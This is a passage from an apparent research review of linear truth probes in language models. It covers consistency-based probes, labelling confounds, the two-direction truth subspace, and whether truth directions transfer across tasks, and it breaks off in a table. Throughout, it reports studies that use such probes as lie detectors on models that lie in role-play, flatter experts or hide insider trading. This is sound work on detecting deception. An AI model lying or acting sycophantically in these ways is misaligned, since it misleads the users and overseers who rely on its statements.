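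The consistency penalty helps rule out a probe for "true and commonly believed" if the data includes true statements that few people believe. Such a statement lacks that property, and so does its negation, which is false. The probe would output 0 for both and incur the full penalty of 1. It could avoid this only by applying one test to affirmative statements ("true and commonly believed") and another to negated statements ("true, or few people believe the opposite"), and a model is unlikely to have a feature that contrived.

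"Believed by most people" is harder to distinguish from truth, because it also applies to exactly one statement in every pair as long as most people have a consistent opinion on each question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give an even harder case, "true in world $w$", where $w$ is some imaginary world. The facts of a world in which Paris is in Italy are as consistent with each other as the facts of ours. No test of logic or probability can distinguish truth in that world from truth in ours, however much unlabelled data it uses, but a single label for "Paris is in France" can.

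Burns had hoped that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features for what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these could pass a consistency test. Their prediction is plausible for models trained on so many people's writing, but the experiments with Alice support it only weakly, because a simpler explanation is that the probes matched words.

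### What labels can and cannot separate

Labelled probes face a different obstacle because researchers can label only statements that they are sure are true or false. They therefore leave out sentences like "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about economics. Among the remaining statements, many properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, and the ones below need very different remedies.

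| What the probe may detect | Statements that would expose it | Can researchers label them? |
|---|---|---|
| True and without negation | True negated statements | Yes |
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | The same facts in slang | Yes |
| True and commonly believed | Little-known or unpopular truths | Yes, if experts agree |
| Accepted by scientists | Truths that scientists reject | Hardly ever |
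| Believed by the person who wrote the labels | That person's own mistakes | No |

The first two are ordinary confounds, and researchers can remove them with more varied sentences. The third takes more care, because a dataset that removes one confound can easily introduce another. TruthfulQA seems suited to the task, since its wrong answers are often popular misconceptions, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier using only six surface features separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones with substantial accuracy. Namjoo and colleagues brought that accuracy down almost to chance by deleting the question-and-answer pairs that contributed most to it, so the problem can be solved, though the work is tedious.

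Nothing comparable works for the last row. Labellers can't separate truth from their own beliefs, because they would have to know which beliefs were wrong, and then they would no longer hold them. If they label a popular error "true", a probe for common belief scores higher than a probe for truth. For example, one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann note is not unambiguously true.

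Arithmetic can partly separate truth from accepted opinion. A computer can label "347 + 286 = 633" as true without relying on human opinion, and few people have ever considered that sum. If a probe classifies thousands of new sums correctly, it is not relying on how often people assert them. But sums can't test how a probe classifies claims about medicine or history, where the gap between truth and accepted opinion matters more.

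No finite set of statements can rule out every rival to truth, because some other property will always agree with truth on every statement in the set. But that argument would count against every measuring instrument. A thermometer that is right at a hundred temperatures could be wrong at the next, yet people trust thermometers because they know how they work and have no reason to expect such a failure. For truth probes, the objection is strong where a model plausibly represents the rival property, as with common belief, and weak where the rival is contrived. It is strongest when a probe is used to judge statements whose truth nobody knows, which is the use people most want.

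### From an accurate probe to a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if a probe followed truth perfectly, its output need not be the model's credence, or how confident the model itself is in a statement. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he thinks. A probe could use a model's activations in the same way, because training adjusts the probe to be accurate regardless of how the model uses the information.

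The outputs of a CCS probe also can't be credences, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair has a confidence penalty of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 0.0001.

Better data can partly address this. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest telling the model about an urn with six yellow and four purple balls, then probing the statement "The ball drawn is purple", with 0.4 as the correct output. Such data would show whether activations carry graded probabilities, but not whose probabilities they are, because the uncle's advice could also be reversed to varying degrees.

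The uncle buys shares according to his own predictions and never uses the reversed ones. Levinstein and Herrmann take the requirement that information be used from Harding, who gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and gives an experimental test for each.

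- For information, train a probe and check that it works on new inputs.
- For use, weaken the information in the activation while leaving everything else as it was, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. A model asked to label statements should become unsure between TRUE and FALSE, for example, and not start producing nonsense.
- For misrepresentation, take inputs that the model gets wrong, move the activation towards the correct value, and check that the output improves.

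Philosophers disagree about the last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark them wrongly. Neither objection applies to the condition of use, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish. Herrmann and Levinstein accept Marks and Tegmark's interventions as the right kind of evidence for use.

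Interventions don't entirely avoid the labelling problem. To show that an intervention changed a model's representation of truth but not of popularity, researchers need a separate probe for popularity, and they need to train it on statements that are true but unpopular or false but popular. Harding accepts that if researchers can't change one property without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

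The same difficulty arises in interpreting a probe's mistakes. If a probe scores a popular misconception as true, the model may hold the misconception, in which case the probe has read it correctly. Or the model may have the right answer while the probe responds to popularity. The score is the same in both cases, so researchers need separate evidence of what the model believes. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that even among models trained specifically for testing lie detectors, many did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. This makes both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors hard to interpret.

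## The view that truth has a small subspace shared across topics and tasks

When a probe fails on negated sentences or on a new dataset, it may have found the wrong feature, or its training data may have been too uniform to separate truth from whatever accompanied it. Two research groups pursued the second explanation in 2024. A group in Heidelberg and at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used simple statements and looked for a two-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction. A group in Hong Kong trained a single boundary between true and false on dozens of datasets.

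In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argue that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of a model's activation space. One direction in this subspace separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but the true and false sides swap when the statements are negated. Bürger and colleagues found such a subspace in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, all small models from 2023 and 2024.

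### Two directions in one formula

Suppose each dataset $i$ covers one topic and has one polarity, so that plain and negated statements about cities count as two datasets. The model for the activation of statement $j$ in that dataset is

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of the dataset. $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive direction, and both their lengths and their directions matter.

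The product $\tau p$ is +1 both for "Beijing is in China", which is true and affirmative, and for "Beijing is not in China", which is false and negated. It is therefore the truth value the sentence would have without the word "not". It matches "close association" in every one of Marks and Tegmark's Beijing examples, so $t_P$ is a more exact version of the feature they had guessed at. Layer-by-layer tests are needed to tell whether the model represents two kinds of truth at once or evaluates the sentence without "not" before applying the negation.

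The formula can fit any single topic exactly. A topic has four average activations (true and false, affirmative and negated), and the formula has four vectors to fit them with: two dataset averages, plus $t_G$ and $t_P$. It is testable only because $t_G$ and $t_P$ must stay the same across topics. Six topics have 24 averages, and the formula has only 12 dataset averages and the two shared directions to match them. If statements about animals had their own truth direction, the fit would be poor.

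Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, Spanish translations, animal classes and general facts. Each topic has affirmative and negated statements. Much of this material came from earlier researchers. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) reused the statements in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* and counted 5,202 of them.

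### Why a probe can get every negated statement backwards

If $t_G = (1, 0)$, $t_P = (0, 2)$, and the dataset averages have been subtracted, a true affirmative statement is at $t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$ and a true negated one is at $t_G - t_P = (1, -2)$. The corresponding false statements are at $(-1, -2)$ and $(-1, 2)$.

A difference-in-means probe trained on the affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the true activations average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the probe has the direction (2, 0).

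| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies all of them correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. Training on both kinds gives a direction parallel to $t_G$ and no errors. The scores are smaller because this probe doesn't use the larger difference along $t_P$, which helped only on affirmative statements.

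The same calculation works for any two vectors. The affirmative-only probe has the direction $2(t_G + t_P)$, and its score for a true negated statement is

$$2(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

The score is negative exactly when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. This is true whatever the angle between them, because the two terms containing $t_G \cdot t_P$ cancel. If the vectors are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can only guess.

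Real activations scatter around these ideal points, so a real probe's accuracy falls somewhere between 0% and 100%. The formula would explain why Marks and Tegmark's city probe misclassified most negated statements in Llama-2-70B but not in Llama-2-13B if $t_P$ were longer than $t_G$ only in the larger model.

The formula also suggests how many negated statements the training data need. If a share $q$ of them are negated and the directions are perpendicular, the difference in means becomes $2[t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P]$. It classifies negated statements correctly when

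$$\lVert t_G\rVert^2 > (1-2q)\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

In the example, $q$ has to exceed three-eighths. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to their training data, but these made up only about 3% of it. A difference-in-means probe trained on that mixture would still reverse negated statements if $t_P$ were at least 4% longer than $t_G$. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but it makes it less surprising that so few extra examples helped so little.

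### How the classifier is trained

Bürger and colleagues named their classifier TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used it in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* to check whether models answered questions about their own sentience truthfully, and they described its training in detail.

1. Subtract the average activation from all the training activations.
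2. Find $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares, which means choosing the two vectors for which $\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$ comes closest to the activations overall.
3. Train a separate logistic regression to distinguish affirmative from negated statements. Its weights give a third direction, for polarity alone.
4. Reduce each activation to two numbers, by multiplying it with $t_G$ and with the polarity direction.
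5. Train a final logistic regression on those two numbers to output the probability that the statement is true.

The vector $t_P$ absorbs the part of the true–false difference that reverses under negation, which keeps that part out of $t_G$. The last two steps don't use $t_P$. If the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the part that reverses cancels out, and $t_G$ is half the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark had therefore already found something very close to $t_G$ when they trained on statements about cities together with their negations. Unlike the difference in means, least squares also recovers $t_G$ from unbalanced data, if the model of the activations is right.

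The polarity direction lets the classifier shift its cut-off when a statement is negated. If the word "not" by itself moves activations up or down along $t_G$, a fixed cut-off will be too high for one polarity and too low for the other. During training, researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average of each dataset, but a single new statement has no dataset to average over.

Researchers have since fitted $t_G$ to newer models with good results. In Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* measured affirmative and negated statements separately and found an AUROC of 1.0 for each, so good results on one polarity were not hiding reversals on the other. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to deceive.

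In Kaiser and Enderby's tests, however, logistic regression was substantially more accurate than either TTPD or the difference in means. They tested models from three families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, on yes-no questions with known answers. Their test design may partly explain the result. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, and in both parts some prompts ordered the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. Logistic regression can learn to discount a distraction in its training data. That helps when researchers know which distractions to expect, but these results are weak evidence of how a probe will do on unfamiliar material.

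### Lies in role-played scenarios

The most ambitious test in *Truth is Universal* used false statements that a model had generated itself. The scenarios came from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which defines a lie as a false statement that a model outputs despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. That paper detected lies by asking the model unrelated follow-up questions and classifying its answers, without looking at activations. Its test cases included lies told during a sale.

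Bürger and colleagues gave 52 such scenarios to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded the replies. According to the group's code page, sciai-lab's *Truth is Universal*, Bürger sorted the replies by hand into honest ones and lies. The classifier had been trained only on short factual statements, so conversations with a purpose and a character to play differed considerably from its training data.

The accuracy on these lies differs from one version of the work to another.

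| Version | Simple statements | Lies in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract in the conference's online listing | 95% | 82% |
| Summary of July 2024 | 94% | 95% |
| Final abstract | 94% | 94% |

The 82% figure is probably the oldest. Bürger and colleagues give it in a conference listing that cites the 2023 preprint by Levinstein and Herrmann, whereas the July summary cites the 2024 journal version. The listing also describes a detector that works "by learning the general truth direction" and doesn't mention TTPD or a separate polarity direction. Conference listings often keep the originally submitted abstract, so the group most likely improved the classifier between submission and July, raising its accuracy from 82% to about 95%.

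The baselines fit this reading, since their scores hardly changed while the detector gained 13 points. In the listing, the detector beats an earlier approach by 11 points, which puts that approach at about 71%. In July, CCS scored 73% (± 12 points) and logistic regression 79% (± 8 points).

The later change, from 95% to 94%, is too small to need an explanation. The July figure has a margin of 2 points, and Bürger and colleagues reported 93.8%, with a margin of 1.5 points, in their slides on the final work. The final version added Mistral-7B to the models with a two-dimensional subspace, but that can't have changed the result for lies told by Llama-3-8B.

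With 52 scenarios, 94% means about 49 correct verdicts and three mistakes. A different set of 52 could easily have produced one mistake or six. If the group developed the classifier further after seeing its results on these scenarios, the final figure may also be slightly too high. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens point out that the conversations were similar in structure and that the true or false statement always came at the end. In their own tests, TTPD transferred poorly to chats that continued after the lie. The result is good evidence that a direction learned from textbook facts can also separate a model's own false statements from its true ones, but much weaker evidence that it can serve as a general lie detector.

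### Whether the general direction is a basic feature

A direction that works on every test so far could still be a combination of features. Kretschmar, commenting on the work online, asked whether $t_G$ is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of others, and proposed two possible combinations. One is a feature for statements that are either true or in French, but not both, which is the kind of combination that Marks had warned about. It agrees with truth on English statements and reverses on French ones. The other is a feature for statements that are true and at the end of a sentence, which would fail in the middle of a text.

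Bürger agreed that nobody could rule out such a mixture, since nobody can test every possible change in the data. He listed the changes under which $t_G$ had still worked reasonably well: new topics, new types of statement, the role-played scenarios (which he thought were the most significant), and sentences ending in an exclamation mark or a closing quotation mark instead of a full stop. He also accepted that it would take many more tests to be highly confident that $t_G$ is elementary, "if something like that even exists".

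The list covers some parts of the question better than others. The new types of statement included sentences joined with "and" or "or" and sentences in German, so a feature tied to English would probably have reduced accuracy on the German ones. The change of punctuation rules out a direction that depends on the full stop itself, but not one that depends on reaching the end of a sentence. Whether $t_G$ is elementary may not matter much for detecting lies, as long as its ingredients occur together in the texts people want to check, but it matters a great deal for predicting where the detector will fail. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, has since studied what the direction is a mixture of, and reports that in small models the number of dimensions truth occupies depends on what the model knows.

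The formula also assumes that true and false statements are mirror images around the dataset average, because $\tau$ is either +1 or −1. Data with equal numbers of true and false statements will always appear to confirm this, since the averages of any two groups of equal size are equally far from the overall average, so testing the assumption requires statements of a third kind.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, invented names to create statements that a model can have no information for or against, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, they found that truth and falsehood are not symmetrical and that these statements have their own signal. Ordinary two-way probes often classified them confidently as true or false. A low score along a truth direction can therefore reflect missing information rather than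 falsehood, which matters if the probe is used as a lie detector.

### One boundary for 17 tasks

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) went beyond simple statements. They asked whether one hyperplane could separate correct from incorrect output in tasks as different as answering trivia questions and summarising news. A hyperplane here is the flat boundary where a linear probe's score is zero, at right angles to the probe's direction.

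They began by showing that a probe trained on one dataset can generalize poorly. Using Llama-2-7b-chat, they trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. A difference-in-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets, which was worse than the probes on TruthfulQA but better than them elsewhere.

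To find a better boundary, they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the other three tasks, which were short factual questions, summaries, and choosing how a passage should continue. Each example paired a prompt with a correct or an incorrect response. Where a dataset already had wrong options, they picked one at random. For most of the rest, they had GPT-4-turbo write convincing but false answers.

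The probes used the outputs of attention heads rather than the residual stream. Heads are units that work in parallel within a layer's attention, and Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 heads, selected the best one or two for every training dataset, and joined the outputs of the selected heads into one list. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so with one head per dataset the list could hold up to 41 × 128 = 5,248 numbers.

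A single boundary in the joined list can draw on one head for trivia questions and another for summaries, so the result is weaker evidence for a single truth direction than the word "hyperplane" suggests. In a smaller comparison, probes on the residual stream did at least three points worse.

Training on varied tasks nevertheless raised accuracy on the three unseen tasks to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference in means, about 15 and 20 points higher than the same methods reached after training on TruthfulQA. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The TruthfulQA probe had done worse because its training data lacked variety, much as Marks had suspected.

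### How much the probes add to asking the model

An accuracy of 70% means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of asking the model whether an answer is right, which a user can always do. Liu and colleagues made that comparison, and also tried judging answers by the probability that the model assigns to them.

| Model | Asking the model | Probability of the answer | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
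|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 64.8% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 72.7% | 66.1% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.1% | 64.3% | 72.2% | 77.1% |

The gain is largest for Mistral-7b, where the difference-in-means probe is 18 points better than asking the model directly. But this was the base version, without the training that makes models good at answering questions, so asking it was unlikely to work well. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the better probe gains about one point and the other gains nothing. Probes seem to add less for models that are better at judging answers when asked, at least when there is no incentive for misleading answers, though three models are too few to be sure. The main reason to use probes would be for situations where the model's own answer can't be trusted, and these datasets don't include any.

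The difference-in-means probe's gains on Llama-2-7b-chat also varied by task, which the average doesn't show. It beat the better of the two baselines by only one or two points on the three sets of factual questions, but by five to nine points on summaries. The probe therefore added least on factual questions, the test task closest to what Marks and Tegmark mean by truth. In the third task, the "correct" continuation of a passage is often the more sensible one, so a probe could do well by detecting plausibility.

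The probes may have identified some false answers by their style. When Liu and colleagues added examples from the test datasets to the training data, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 64% to 90% on one set of summaries and from 81% to 96% on the other, but by only three to six points on short factual questions. The correct summaries came from the original datasets and the false ones from a language model, so a probe trained on both could have learned to recognise the language model's style. This problem is less of a concern for the results on unseen tasks, but it could still affect them because many of the training tasks also used machine-written errors.

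Liu and colleagues then retrained the whole of Llama-2-7b-chat to judge answers, which gave 77.7% accuracy on the unseen tasks. When they applied the probes' boundaries from the original model to the retrained one without adjusting them, accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for logistic regression and from 70% to 74% for the difference in means. They take this as a sign that the retrained model separates correct from incorrect answers more cleanly along the same boundary. They did no interventions, so they left open whether the model uses the boundary to produce its output.

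### What each group means by "universal"

Bürger and colleagues explain in their slides that they call the representation universal because they found it in several language models. The models share an arrangement of two directions, one that doesn't depend on a statement's polarity and one that reverses with it. They can't share the vectors themselves, because each model has its own activation space. The tests on new topics and statement types also support the authors' claim that, for factual statements and lies about facts, $t_G$ is general within each model.

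Liu and colleagues use "universal" to mean that a single boundary within one model works across tasks, including on kinds of data the boundary wasn't trained on. They repeated the experiment on three models to see whether each had such a boundary, and found that the boundaries worked better in the two stronger models.

Either claim could hold without the other. Every model might have the same two-dimensional arrangement for simple facts but a quite different direction for judging summaries. Or one model might have a boundary that works for every task while other models have none. The 94% accuracy on simple statements shows a clean separation, but on a narrow range of material. The 70% accuracy on unseen tasks covers a much wider range, but an unknown share of the errors occurs because the models themselves don't know the answers. That accuracy could come from one direction shared by all tasks,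 or from several directions similar enough that a compromise between them works fairly well.

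## The view that truth directions range from general to specific

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that each kind of task has its own truth direction and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues proposed the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis in February 2026 to reconcile this view with the evidence for a shared direction. Under this hypothesis, a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of truth to ones that work for only one kind.

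### A separate direction for each task

Azizian and colleagues treat "truth" as the correctness of a model's own answer. They gave questions from seven datasets to Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, used a language model to judge the answers, and trained a logistic regression probe for each dataset. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA cover general facts, and the other four datasets cover reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and mathematical word problems.

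Probes transferred well among the three general-knowledge datasets and mostly failed elsewhere. In the Qwen model, the directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

"Orthogonal" is too strong here, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a correlation of 0.59, similarity accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer.

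Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most of the numbers in an activation a weight of zero. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers with nonzero weights. But when several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe keeps one more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can use different numbers and still respond to the same thing.

The plotted activations formed clusters by task, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was minor by comparison. The clusters show that activations for biology questions differ from activations for sums, as expected, but not that the truth direction changes between tasks. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, for example, each dataset has its own average activation, but all datasets share the same two truth directions.

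Combining tasks didn't fix the transfer failures, which makes them harder to explain away. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. They then used labelled data from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six directions. That sum also did worse, so part of the direction they needed could not be built from the other six.

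Their most elaborate attempt was a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a gate that learned which to use for each input. On a new task, the mixture did no better than one linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when the researchers used the test task to choose the mixture's settings. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a gate can only learn to sort the kinds of input it has seen.

However, a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that the geometries are "irreconcilable". They argue instead that the seven directions overlap little, because adding them together worked about as well as joint training, and directions that overlapped much would have interfered with one another.

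The results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use a probe on unfamiliar questions. Azizian and colleagues aimed for probes that would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### A strong signal in the answer that transfers poorly

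Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already found poor transfer, even with better probes. They let models answer freely, in replies such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Researchers usually probe the last token of a reply, but Orgad and colleagues probed the exact answer, here "Hartford", because changing it would change whether the reply is correct. Probing there raised the AUROC in every case below.

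| Model | Token probed | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Last | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Last | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Exact answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

(Winobias tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to.)

Orgad and colleagues then tested transfer between ten datasets in four models. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on datasets they weren't trained on, but the scoring was generous because it also counted a reversed ranking as success, turning an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The transferred probes rarely beat a score that needs no training and is based on the model's confidence in the tokens of its answer. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense,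 so Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth.

This is the right comparison for deciding whether a transferred probe is worth using. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because two methods can have the same AUROC but rank individual answers differently.

Later studies confirm the poor transfer but suggest that the perpendicular directions are less important. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between directions was below 0.17 for most pairs and never exceeded 0.31. They concluded that models represent different notions of correctness in independent subspaces.

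One of their own results counts against this. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for science and biology had a cosine below 0.16, but choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 points more accurate than choosing the model's most probable answer. The biology direction gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues estimated each subject's direction from only 10 to 30 examples, so the low cosine may largely reflect noise. The science direction did not transfer to choosing the natural continuation of a passage, where it lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

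Probes score considerably higher when they are trained on more varied data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right, rather than whether the answer was correct. Correct and incorrect answers were followed by the right word equally often, so an answer's length or style alone couldn't predict the label. They trained small neural networks this way on only TriviaQA and tested them on two new datasets in three small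 models. The networks scored between 0.57 and 0.74 and beat conventionally trained ones in five of six comparisons.

The networks also beat linear probes in five of the six, but the labels may favour them. Whether an added word such as "True" is labelled correct depends on the combination of that word and the answer's correctness, like the XORs that Marks wrote about. A linear probe can detect this combination only if the language model has already computed it, while a neural network can compute it itself. The network could equally well combine the added word with the answer's length, which would bring the confound back. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

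### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues defined five types of truth and designed their datasets to find out which differences between them matter. They ran their main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
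| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Gemini-3-Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, which uses 4,000 examples adapted from an existing dataset. Some false statements contain "not", while others change a number or a name, so that a probe can't rely on one kind of wording.

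In the sycophantic lies, the model switched its answer to a science question to agree with a supposed expert. Each lie has a matching honest case with the same question and expert biography, except that the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

The model switched to the expert's answer only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been less confident. Some of these "lies" may therefore be changes of mind, since deferring to a physics professor is reasonable when unsure. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model gave its original answer a probability above 0.5. Keeping only cases where the original answer was correct gave similar results.

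Their other new dataset, expectation-inverted lying, reuses Azaria and Mitchell's statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements. A true statement violates the instruction, so Ying and colleagues label it a lie, which makes the labels the exact reverse of literal truth.

Probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also worked on some earlier tests in which models deceive to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying.

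Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types. Because the labels were reversed, the second probe would score near 0 on ordinary statements if it had learned only literal truth, and near 1 if it had learned only honesty. Its score suggests that it learned some of both, with more weight on literal truth.

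When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that the narrower probes had failed because their training data didn't isolate the general direction. Researchers dispute whether joint training proves that the domains share a feature.

Their five types differ in subject but are all easy. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the difficulty instead, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements about cities also worked on their negations and on two such statements joined together. It did much worse on statements that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored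 0.82, so the model's activations did encode whether these statements were true, but along a different direction.

A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred well to a very different subject, averaging 0.96 on the three simpler kinds of city statement. But it did much worse on sums with two or three operations. The activations for true and false versions of those sums overlapped heavily, so the model may not have computed which were correct. Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer, so they can't rule out an effect of length.

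Vicidomini found that the truth directions for different categories of fact are arranged similarly across small models, with an average agreement of 0.798 across 91 pairs of models. This similarity makes it less likely that the differences between categories are just noise. It is still unclear whether arithmetic, which a model has to compute rather than recall, fits the same arrangement.

### Why weighted cosine similarity predicts transfer

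The ordinary cosine between most of the directions in Ying and colleagues' study was near zero, even for definitions and empirical facts, where transfer was almost perfect. Their weighted version, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, predicts transfer far better. It is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test data. For a test activation $x$,

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \mathrm{corr}(u\cdot x,\; v\cdot x)$$

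Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have directions (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. Weighting each number by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98, because the second number hardly varies and both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first. The probes would therefore classify nearly every text the same way.

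To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues compare a probe with another one trained on the test dataset itself. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why this works so well. Let $s$ be the difference between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

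$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The second formula holds when the test dataset's own probe is almost perfect, so that its scores amount to the true labels. The cosine is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and those labels.

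| $s$ | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
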